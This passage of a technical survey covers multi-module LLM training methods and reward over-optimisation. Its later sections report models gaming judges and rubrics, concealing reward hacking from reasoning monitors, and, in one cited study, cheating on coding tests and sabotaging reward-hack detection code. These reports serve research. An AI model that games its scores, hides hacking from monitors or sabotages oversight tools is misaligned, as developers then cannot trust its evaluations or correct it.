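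The results are averages over four random subsets of the test questions. All are multiples of 0.25 points, which suggests 100 questions per subset. The standard error would then be about 2.5 points on MATH, so a gain of 3.5 points there is weak evidence on its own. Chance is a less likely explanation given the gains on the other tests and on a harder version of GSM8K, where MALT scored 84.75% and supervised training with voting scored 76.75%.

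The researchers also replaced one trained module at a time with its untrained version and kept the vote. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points in all nine cases. On GSM8K, it fell from 90.5% to 87.0% without the trained generator, 85.75% without the trained verifier and 86.25% without the trained refiner. Removing a module altogether also reduced accuracy on every test. All three modules therefore seem to have learned something useful. However, the researchers did not train a version of the system on copied scores with the same DPO step, so it is unclear whether the averaged values were a better source of labels.

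### Learned rewards for each module

Running the rest of the system for every candidate text takes a lot of compute, so *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to predict the result. A single language model reads a module's input and output, and a separate final layer for each module returns a number, the module's local reward. A higher local reward is meant to indicate a higher expected score for the whole system.

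To collect training data for the reward model, the system runs up to a chosen module, which writes two candidate outputs. The rest of the system then runs several times on each candidate, and the candidate with the higher average score is preferred. The reward model trains on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. On the mountain question, the good query averages 0.5 and a bad query averages 0, so the good query is preferred without any need for a threshold at 0.5.

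Once the local rewards are accurate, each module can train separately without running the whole system. Modules with trainable weights can use reinforcement learning with the local reward, while those with only a prompt or a few settings can use a search. But a change to one module can make the other modules' rewards inaccurate. A better answering module, for example, may succeed with passages that used to be useless. OPTIMAS therefore collects a small batch of new comparisons after each change and updates the reward model. It also keeps a change only if the whole system's score improves on a small validation set.

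Wu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the method reaches a point where changing any one module alone cannot improve the system. A better system may still exist, but reaching it would require changing two modules together. For example, a new query format might help only if the answering module learned to read the corresponding results at the same time.

Across five systems, the average relative improvement over strong competing methods was 11.92%. The systems included prompts, model choices and other settings as well as weights, so this figure does not measure how well local rewards work for training weights.

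In MAPoRL (Park et al., 2025), several language models answer a question separately and then discuss it over several rounds. A verifier scores the correctness of their answers, and the models earn additional rewards for correcting mistakes and persuading others. The models then train on these scores and rewards by reinforcement learning. The additional rewards give credit for useful contributions during the discussion, but the developers have to decide in advance what counts as useful and how much to reward it.

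Credit estimates for individual messages are still rare. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, labelled 84 works by the smallest unit that receives a training signal. The unit was an agent in 23 works, a role in 10 and a message in only two. Only one of those two explicitly estimated how a different message would have changed the result. The works were curated rather than randomly sampled, so the counts show where researchers have concentrated their work, not how common each method is in practice.

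### One preference loss over the whole system

Sometimes no module is clearly at fault. Wang and colleagues asked a system that combined GPT-4 with the image generator DALL-E for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. GPT-4's captions described increasing anger, and each picture matched its caption, but in one of two attempts the three pictures together did not show a clear progression. Scoring each caption or picture alone would not have revealed the problem.

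Their method, SysDPO, compares whole runs and needs no score for any single module. SysDPO-Direct puts the probability of the whole run, which has one factor for each generated text, into the ordinary DPO loss. The margin between a preferred and a rejected run is then a sum of the modules' margins, $m = m_1 + m_2 + \dots$, and the gradient for module $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(y_i^w \mid x_i^w) - \nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(y_i^l \mid x_i^l)\big).$$

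Each module compares its own two texts, but all modules share the weight $\sigma(-\beta m)$, where $m$ is the sum of their margins. If $\beta = 0.1$, the answering module's margin is 30 and the query-writer's is still 0, the shared weight is about 0.05, whereas a separate DPO loss for the query-writer would give it a weight of 0.5. Once one module's margin is large, the others learn little more from that pair. This avoids unnecessary changes, but it can leave a weak query-writer untrained if the answering module learns faster.

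SysDPO-Direct avoids penalizing the query in run B only because run A has the identical query and the two cancel. If run B had a different but equally good query, the method would penalize that query along with the wrong answer. It therefore relies on other pairs to correct the error, as do methods that copy the score to every module.

SysDPO-Direct needs the intermediate texts of both runs, but most preference datasets contain only an input and two final outputs. SysDPO-Sampling handles these datasets by adding up the ways in which the system could have produced an output $z$:

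$$p_\theta(z \mid x) \approx \sum_{\alpha} \pi_{\theta_1}(y^\alpha \mid x)\,\pi_{\theta_2}(z \mid x, y^\alpha).$$

The exact sum would cover every possible intermediate text. SysDPO-Sampling uses only a few likely and distinct texts, $y^\alpha$, and generates new ones after every update.

This sum is a form of credit assignment. Suppose the query-writer chooses between a good and a bad query with equal probability. The answering module says "yes" 70% of the time after the good query and 20% of the time after the bad one. The good query then accounts for 78% of the probability of "yes", but only 27% of the probability of "no". Training the system to prefer "yes" to "no" therefore favors the good query, even though the data contain no queries. It raises the good query's log-probability with a weight proportional to 0.78 − 0.27, or about 0.5, and lowers the bad query's with the same weight.

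### What SysDPO's guarantee assumes

Wang and colleagues prove that SysDPO-Direct can recover the judges' preferences over final outputs. In the ideal solution, the odds that a judge prefers $z$ to $z'$ equal the ratio of the system's probabilities for them, raised to the power $\beta$:

$$\frac{P(z \succ z' \mid x)}{P(z' \succ z \mid x)} = \left(\frac{p_\theta(z \mid x)}{p_\theta(z' \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

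The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the training data cover every combination of intermediate and final texts, that training reaches the lowest possible loss, and that the reference model gives every text the same probability. No language model meets the last condition, because a model that did would write random tokens. Wang and colleagues use this condition to describe the ideal case of unlimited preference data, where a reference model should be unnecessary.

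Judges see only final outputs, so two runs with the same answer tie. Under these assumptions, the ideal system must give both runs the same probability, whatever queries they contain. On the mountain question, it would write the good query and "Tamalpais hiking trails" equally often and answer correctly equally often after each. Wang and colleagues describe this as a model capable enough to extract sufficient information from any intermediate text. An answering module that needs the search results cannot do that, so the theorem does not guarantee that SysDPO will teach a real query-writer to search well, and experiments have to show whether it does.

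### Joint and separate training in experiments

To test SysDPO-Direct, Wang and colleagues trained a system in which Llama-3-8B writes three captions and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, draws the pictures. The prompts asked for a quality such as brightness to increase from one picture to the next. An image-scoring model gave the pictures scores $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ for that quality, and the score of the whole sequence was

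$$q = -\left(a_1 - a_3 + \left|a_2 - \frac{a_1 + a_3}{2}\right|\right).$$

The smooth sequence 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 gets a score of 0.8. The uneven sequence 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 gets 0.5, and the smooth sequence in reverse gets −0.8. The researchers used scores like these to make 6,000 pairs of sequences.

| System | Average score | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.20 | 32% |
| Best of four untrained attempts | 0.16 | 67% |
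| Only the image generator trained | −0.03 | 38% |
| Only the language model trained | 0.23 | 65% |
| Both trained together | 0.25 | 73% |

Joint training raised the share of sequences in the correct order from 32% to 73%. Most of the gain came from better captions, since training the language model alone reached 65%. Training the image generator as well added the other 8 points. The same image-scoring model ranked the training pairs and scored the test, so part of the gain may reflect how that particular model scores images. Taking the best of four attempts from the untrained system reached 67%, but this requires generating four times as many images and running a scoring model every time someone uses the system.

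A second experiment compared joint training with separate DPO for each module, which the first had not done. It used SysDPO-Sampling on two copies of Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat. One model drafted an answer, and the other used the draft to write the final one. GPT-4 Turbo judged the final answers to 193 instructions against the dataset's preferred answers and the untrained system's answers.

| Training | Wins against the dataset's answers | Wins against the untrained system |
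|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8% | |
| Separate DPO for each model | 16.6% | 57.3% |
| SysDPO, first model only | 16.0% | 60.4% |
| SysDPO, second model only | 18.1% | 63.9% |
| SysDPO, both models | 19.8% | 66.4% |

Joint training outperformed separate DPO by 3.2 points on one measure and 9.1 on the other. With 193 instructions, the figure of 66.4% has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 9.1-point difference is moderately strong evidence and the 3.2-point difference is weak. Part of the advantage may arise because separate training used pairs of finished answers to train the first model, although its job in the system was to write a draft for another model.

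The number of drafts sampled per instruction made little difference. The trained system beat the untrained one 68.5% of the time with two drafts and 68.2% with four. Wang and colleagues also tried a system of three models, in which two wrote drafts and the third combined them. After joint training with unchanged settings, it beat its untrained version 58% of the time, a smaller gain than with two models. They did not compare it with separate training, so it is still unknown whether joint training keeps its advantage as systems grow.

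## Over-optimising an imperfect score

Over-optimisation is the stage of training at which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure levels off or falls. Reward hacking is when a model reaches high scores in ways its developers did not intend. In the SysDPO image experiment, the system may have raised its scores partly by learning the quirks of the image-scoring model.

Over-optimisation depends on scoring errors that are consistent enough for the model to learn. Suppose a language-model judge marks answers to the mountain question and passes one wrong answer in ten at random. Every wrong answer then has the same chance of passing, so the model can't learn to write wrong answers that pass more often. Now suppose the judge passes every wrong answer that contains the words "both sources confirm". The model may rarely write this phrase at first, but training makes it more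 common, and the judge then passes more wrong answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the harmless case. Let an output's true quality be $X$ and its score $X + Z$, where $Z$ is an error independent of $X$. If both have normal distributions with mean zero, the average quality of outputs with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}\, s.$$

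If quality has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5, quality rises on average by two thirds of a point for each extra point of score. The slope is always positive, so errors of this kind reduce the gain in quality but never make average quality fall. If it does fall, either the errors have a different distribution or they grow on the outputs that training favours.

### The curve under a gold-standard reward model

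Measuring over-optimisation takes a very large number of quality judgements, which are expensive to collect from people. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised language models against a proxy and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

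They optimised either with PPO, without a KL penalty, or with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. They measured the distance from the starting model as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for $n = 16$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$.

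In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two simple formulas fitted the gold scores, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the method and the reward model. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty.) Setting the formulas' derivatives to zero gives the positions of the peaks.

| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
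| Gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Height of the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which all the gain is gone | 2 times the peak distance | 2.72 times the peak distance |

With made-up constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ peaks at $d = 2$, a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, reinforcement learning peaks at $d = 4.5$, a divergence of about 20.

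Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and its predictions held when they checked them up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning has less evidence behind it and fails near the starting point, where it implies an infinite slope. The gold model also leaves out the errors of human labellers, who sometimes prefer responses that only look good. A model trained on their choices can over-optimise that mistake too.

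### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models delayed the fall. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while $\beta$ decreased smoothly as size increased. In the made-up example, reducing $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.33 moves the peak from $d = 4.5$ to 7.6 and raises its height from 1.8 to 2.5.

More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not raise the gold score, whereas using four times as much new data raised it substantially.

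A larger policy gained less from training because it was better to begin with. But policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, so a stronger policy did not exploit the reward model any faster in this experiment. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate an evaluator.

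Developers often add a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. Surprisingly, at a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score. It made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping early would. The researchers caution that this could depend on their settings. If it holds generally, developers who drop the penalty lose little protection against over-optimisation, provided they have an independent measure of quality for deciding when to stop.

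If developers divide the same total distance $d$ into $k$ stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels for each, the fitted formula predicts that the gold score will be higher by $\beta d \log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same at every stage and that the stages' distances sum to the total. The experiments did not test this prediction.

Another common remedy is an ensemble, which scores each output with several reward models. Suppose an honest answer gets 0.6 from all three models, and a trick answer gets 0.9 from two of them and 0.2 from the third. Averaging the scores ranks the trick answer higher, at 0.67 to 0.6, but taking the minimum ranks the honest answer higher, at 0.6 to 0.2. If all three models score the trick answer above the honest one, neither method helps. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found systematic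 errors shared by the models in an ensemble, so ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, yet it produces a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops widening a margin once it reaches a fixed size, each with seven strengths of the KL penalty. Instead of a gold score, they used the rate at which GPT-4 judged the trained model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

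For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. With weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best a quarter of the way through their first pass over the data. They had not yet seen any pair twice, so the decline cannot come from memorising repeated examples. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately. IPO was the least affected and showed little or no decline with the largest model. This supports the argument for giving every pair a finite target margin.

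Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form that fits best-of-$n$, fitted about as well. The data therefore show that the curve rises and then falls, but not that DPO follows the reinforcement-learning formula in particular.

In the derivation of DPO, the policy's log-ratio to the reference model serves as its reward. Each pair fixes only the difference between two of these rewards, and almost all possible texts appear in no pair. Suppose there are three possible answers with equal reference probabilities, and the data contain one choice of answer 1 over answer 2 and one of answer 2 over answer 1. The loss is lowest whenever answers 1 and 2 are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, which put nearly all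 the probability on answer 3 even though it was never compared with another answer.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions. Under all three losses, both sequences in the pair lost probability, as in likelihood displacement, while some sequences outside it gained a substantial amount. Reinforcement learning would check this drift by sampling such sequences and scoring them, which offline DPO does not do.

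Length was one easy pattern for the models to extrapolate beyond the data. People tend to prefer longer summaries, and the smaller models' log-ratios tracked length more closely than the larger models' did. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline. Neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly reliably indicated the win rate, so developers who train with DPO need an outside measure of quality to know when to stop.

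### Rubrics marked by language models

By 2026, many developers were using rubrics to train models on open-ended tasks, scoring each response for GRPO by the weighted share of criteria it met. Separate criteria are easier to inspect than a single grade, but a model can still learn to exploit the judge that applies them.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the gold standard. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the stronger judge on 92% of both.

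Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and calculated what share of that credit all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed between 15% and 21% | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, the model was mostly learning by the end to gain credit it did not deserve. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on medical questions. These rates are probably too low, because a criterion counted only if the whole panel rejected it.

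The judge gave unearned credit through three kinds of mistake, in roughly equal numbers. It accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed a claim that the answer never stated, or accepted something on the right topic that was not what the criterion required. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions. This is a bad sign for ensembles of judges, which work best when their members make different kinds of mistakes.

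*Rubric Dropout*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), tracked the divergence on questions unlike those used in training. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token. On medical questions, the gold score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The training judge's score kept rising, reaching 72%, and the gap between the two scores widened from 29 points to as much as 44. On science questions, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

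Late in training, the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria such as "well-organized" but had little content. Every late answer to a science question reached the length limit. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could explain a gap between the scores, but not why the gold score fell while the other rose.

Some other change in training could have caused the decline in these studies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the cause directly by adding a known flaw to the proxy score. Their proxy was a Qwen3.5-27B judge's score plus a 0.5 bonus whenever an answer had one chosen feature, such as praising itself. The judge's score without the bonus was the clean measure.

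A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight settings. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, training without a bonus raised its score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Only the bonus differed between the two runs, so this comparison is stronger evidence about cause than a divergence between judges.

The model took between 68 and 478 steps to find a flaw. On instruction-following tasks, it found a bonus for particular words at step 116, one for a particular format at step 301, and one for self-praise at step 478. Early in training, the favoured words had appeared slightly more often in good answers than in bad ones, so ordinary learning was already making them more common. Self-praise had appeared more often in bad answers. A flaw that rewards something good answers already contain may therefore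 cause trouble soonest.

### Scores that leave something out

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the stronger judge against the same model before training. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

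On a seven-point scale, training on the rubrics raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and only 9% was on errors and other things to avoid. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs much more easily than all the ways it could go wrong. The results are consistent with this imbalance causing the longer, less accurate answers, but the researchers did not test that by training on a rebalanced rubric.

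Adding two sound scores together can also produce a flawed one. Li, Woo and colleagues studied models that earned one reward for a correct answer and another for a short one. Suppose each reward is worth 1. A careful solution that is right 40% of the time but too long would earn 0.4 on average, while a short guess that is almost never right would earn about 1, so training would favour guessing. In one of their examples, a model trained on the sum answered a question about remainders in eight tokens and got it wrong.

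Their remedy is to reward brevity only when the answer is correct. With Qwen3-4B, the share of problems solved within four attempts was 58.1% under this rule and 22.0% with the plain sum. Responses were still 44% shorter than after training for correctness alone. Many developers of compound systems face the same choice, because they want fewer tool calls as well as right answers. Truong and colleagues' small penalties for calls and steps give failed runs a higher score the sooner they fail. Rewarding economy only in successful runs would prevent that.

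### Changing the rubric or the judge

The simplest remedy is a stronger judge, which helped in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments but did not fully solve the problem. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. When the panel judged answers to medical questions without the rubric, overall quality still fell, but by roughly half as much with the stronger judge.

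Yang, Guo and colleagues instead kept the cheap judge and removed a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria from the score at every step. All the runs in a GRPO group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns credit only some of the time.

The method leaves the average advantage unchanged, apart from a scale factor that GRPO removes, but adds more noise when the advantage depends on fewer criteria. Suppose a run leads its group by 1 point and each criterion has an even chance of removal. The lead's variance is 0.25 if it comes entirely from one criterion, but 0.025 if it comes equally from ten. The researchers offer this as motivation, not as a proven explanation.

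The table gives the gold judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600, and "unearned credit" is the share of all criteria that the training judge passed but the gold judge rejected during those steps.

| Questions | Criteria removed | Peak | Late | Unearned credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medical | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
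| Medical | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Random removal slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, ordinary training stopped at its peak would have scored 67.5, about ten points more than the best late average with removal. Periodic checks by a good judge therefore help more here than changing the score, although the two can be combined. Each setting had only one training run, but the late score improved in at least one removal setting for every model size and both subjects.

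Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none. The method also works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of being removed, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria together raises that chance to one in two, and doing so improved the gold scores further. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the runs in a group, ended up doing worse than ordinary training.

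Other researchers repair the rubric, as Li, Song and colleagues (2026) do during training in *CARE*. At each step, a judge compares the highest-scoring run on each question with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the run has exploited a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a prohibition, and any later run that breaks the prohibition scores zero. If the run has not exploited a criterion, the judge turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

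For example, one request asked for a sports broadcast script, and the rubric checked only that the answer was "a script". The model wrote Python code. The repaired rubric ruled out programming scripts.

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged a 7-billion-parameter model's answers during training, and Gemini 3 Pro measured how often the model's answers beat GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, this win rate peaked around step 100 and then declined. Two general rules against reward hacking postponed the decline to about step 220. With repairs, the win rate was still rising at step 300, where it reached 47%.

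The reference answers were essential for recognising hacking. Stronger judges agreed with 95.2% of the decisions made with a reference answer, but with 65.3% of those made without one. Needing a reference answer limits the method to tasks for which developers can obtain a good one in advance.

*Rubric Armor*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), repairs rubrics before training begins. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric to catch it. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the revised rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt.

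The researchers then trained three models with GRPO on each set of rubrics, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The advantage held when the comparison controlled for length and formatting, which suggests that the models were not just writing longer answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence about reward hacking. They report only final scores, so it is unclear whether the repairs prevented a decline during training or gave a better score to train on from the start.

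Developers who cannot afford a gold judge may be able to find the peak using the model they are training. Mahmoud and colleagues sample answers from the model with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less likely the same model is to write those answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to do without the rubric what it could already do with it. In all four of their main runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so in runs with the weak judge it never indicated that training should stop.

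### Hidden shortcuts and wider effects

Developers can also look for reward hacking in the reasoning a model writes before its answer, but training that puts pressure on this reasoning can hide the hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run of this kind, which was not part of any production model.

According to the report's figures, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of hacks, there were about 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant,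 which suggests that the direct pressure caused the change.

Training therefore made the model write less about hacking without making it hack less. A compound system could have the same problem if its score penalised suspicious words in the messages between modules, since developers often read those messages to find out why a run succeeded.

A model can also learn to cheat a program that checks its answers, and this can affect its behaviour beyond the task. For *Natural Emergent Misalignment* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making the program exit before a test could fail. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where such cheating was possible.

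The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to its training. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated on the tasks. The experiment shows that realistic training can produce these effects, but not how often they would arise if the researchers had not given the model knowledge of how to cheat.

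### How far each loss can push

One round of filtered fine-tuning has a fixed target, which is the old distribution with the failed runs removed. If a share $p$ of runs pass, each passing run becomes $1/p$ times as likely under the target, and the KL divergence of the target from the old model is $\log(1/p)$. If a quarter of the runs pass, the divergence is 1.39, and a trick that fools the evaluator can become at most four times as common in that round. This limit assumes that the model learns the target exactly, and training for too long on a few kept runs could push the increase past it.

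Suppose 1% of runs use a trick that always passes, and the other 99% are honest attempts that pass 60% of the time. After one round of training on the runs that pass, the trick's share rises to 1.7%. If developers repeat this on new questions and honest attempts get no better, the share reaches 63% after ten rounds. Keeping the best of 16 runs compounds similarly. With perfect imitation, three rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 4,096 runs from the original model, and the divergence from that model grows from 1.8 after one round to 7.3 after three. Stopping after one round therefore provides most of the protection against over-optimisation, and the supervised loss provides little.

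With DPO, the evaluator's mistakes can affect training only through the recorded pairs. If no recorded run contains the phrase "both sources confirm", the evaluator's tendency to overrate that phrase cannot affect training. However, fixed pairs do not limit how far the model moves. When one text in a pair is always preferred, the loss keeps widening the margin between the two, and the model can drift towards texts that no evaluator has scored.

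Reinforcement learning keeps sampling new texts from the changed model and scoring them with the evaluator, so it can find evaluator mistakes that were absent from the original runs. The model still has to produce a trick by chance before training can reinforce it. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest this is why their model missed two of the eight planted flaws, both of which rewarded features that were rare in those tasks.

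Gao and colleagues' comparison of best-of-$n$ with PPO is the closest empirical test of these arguments. Best-of-$n$ stands in for one round of filtered fine-tuning with perfect imitation, although no model was trained on the chosen responses. At the same KL divergence, best-of-$n$ had gained more and over-optimised more, because some of PPO's divergence comes from changes that do not affect the score. At the same proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO began with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores but reached a higher gold peak, so further searching did not simply make the result worse.

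Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured the decline under DPO, but they used different models and a different gold standard, so their peak scores are not comparable with those for PPO. None of these studies trained with all three losses on the same flawed evaluator while tracking a gold score. The claim that one round of filtered fine-tuning over-optimises least and reinforcement learning most therefore still rests on argument, not direct measurement.

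## Random errors in scores and preference labels

Random errors give a model no pattern to exploit, unlike the consistent errors that lead to over-optimisation, but they still put wrong runs into the training data and reverse some preference pairs. They affect each of the three losses differently.

### One noisy evaluator and three losses

Suppose an evaluator passes 90% of right runs and 10% of wrong ones, and one run in ten is right. Suppose also that its errors are independent of content, so every right run has the same chance of failing and every wrong run has the same chance of passing. On average, 1,000 runs then divide as follows:

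| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Failed | 10 | 810 | 820 |

Filtered fine-tuning keeps the 180 passing runs, half of which are wrong. The evaluator rarely passes a wrong run, but wrong runs are nine times as common as right ones. These errors do the most damage on the hardest questions. On a question that the system gets right half the time, 90% of the kept runs would be right, compared with only about 8% on a question that it gets right 1% of the time.

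A system that imitated the kept runs exactly would improve from 10% right to 50%. If developers then sampled and scored new runs from it, 90% of the next kept set would be right, and about 99% of the one after that. Each round multiplies the odds of a right run by 9, which is 0.9 divided by 0.1. Training for longer on the first kept set would not have this effect, because that set would still contain the same 90 wrong runs.

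For this loss, passing a wrong run is a worse mistake than failing a right one. If an evaluator fails 20% of right runs but never passes a wrong one, every run it keeps is right. But when only about 10% of runs are right, an evaluator that passes all of them along with 20% of the wrong ones keeps a set that is only 36% right.

In reinforcement learning, both kinds of mistake shrink the average update equally. Let $a$ be the share of right runs that pass and $b$ the share of wrong runs that pass. If $s(y)$ is the true score of output $y$, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, its average noisy score is $b + (a-b)\,s(y)$. The constant $b$ drops out of the policy gradient for the same reason that a baseline does, which leaves

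$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{s}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = (a-b)\;\mathbb{E}\big[s(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\tilde{s}$ is the noisy score. The expected gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to 0.8 of its size, whatever the success rate. Individual updates are still often wrong, since half of the runs with positive advantages are wrong runs. GRPO's rescaling shrinks the update further. The noisy pass rate is 18%, so the standard deviation of the scores rises from 0.30 to 0.38, and with large groups the expected update is about 0.62 of its clean size.

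For DPO, pairing every passing run with every failing run gives this mixture:

| Preferred run | Rejected run | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 49.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 49.4% |
| Wrong | Right | 0.6% |
| Right | Right | 0.6% |

Reversed pairs are rare because they require two mistakes at once. Pairs of two wrong runs are a larger problem. They make up about half the pairs, and chance decides which run is labeled as preferred. At first the updates from these pairs cancel on average. But the labels are fixed, so DPO favors the same run each time a pair is repeated and keeps widening a meaningless margin between the two.

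In a compound system, later modules add similar noise to an earlier module's score. In the earlier example with lucky guesses, the answering module was right 80% of the time after a good query and 50% after a bad one, so $a-b$ for the query-writer is only 0.3 even with a perfect evaluator. With the noisy evaluator, the answer passes 74% of the time after a good query and 50% after a bad one, so the difference falls to 0.24, the product of 0.3 and 0.8.

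Scoring each run several times helps if the errors are independent. With a majority vote of three such evaluators, 97.2% of right runs and 2.8% of wrong ones would pass, and 79% of the kept runs would be right, compared with half for a single evaluator. But language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of evaluator errors in reinforcement learning and reports that nine leading judges together were worth only about two independent votes.

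### When noise reverses learning

The factor $a-b$, which statisticians call Youden's index, also determines whether noise reverses learning. If right runs pass more often than wrong ones, the expected gradient points towards right runs. The expected gradient is zero if both pass equally often, and training makes the system worse if wrong runs pass more often.

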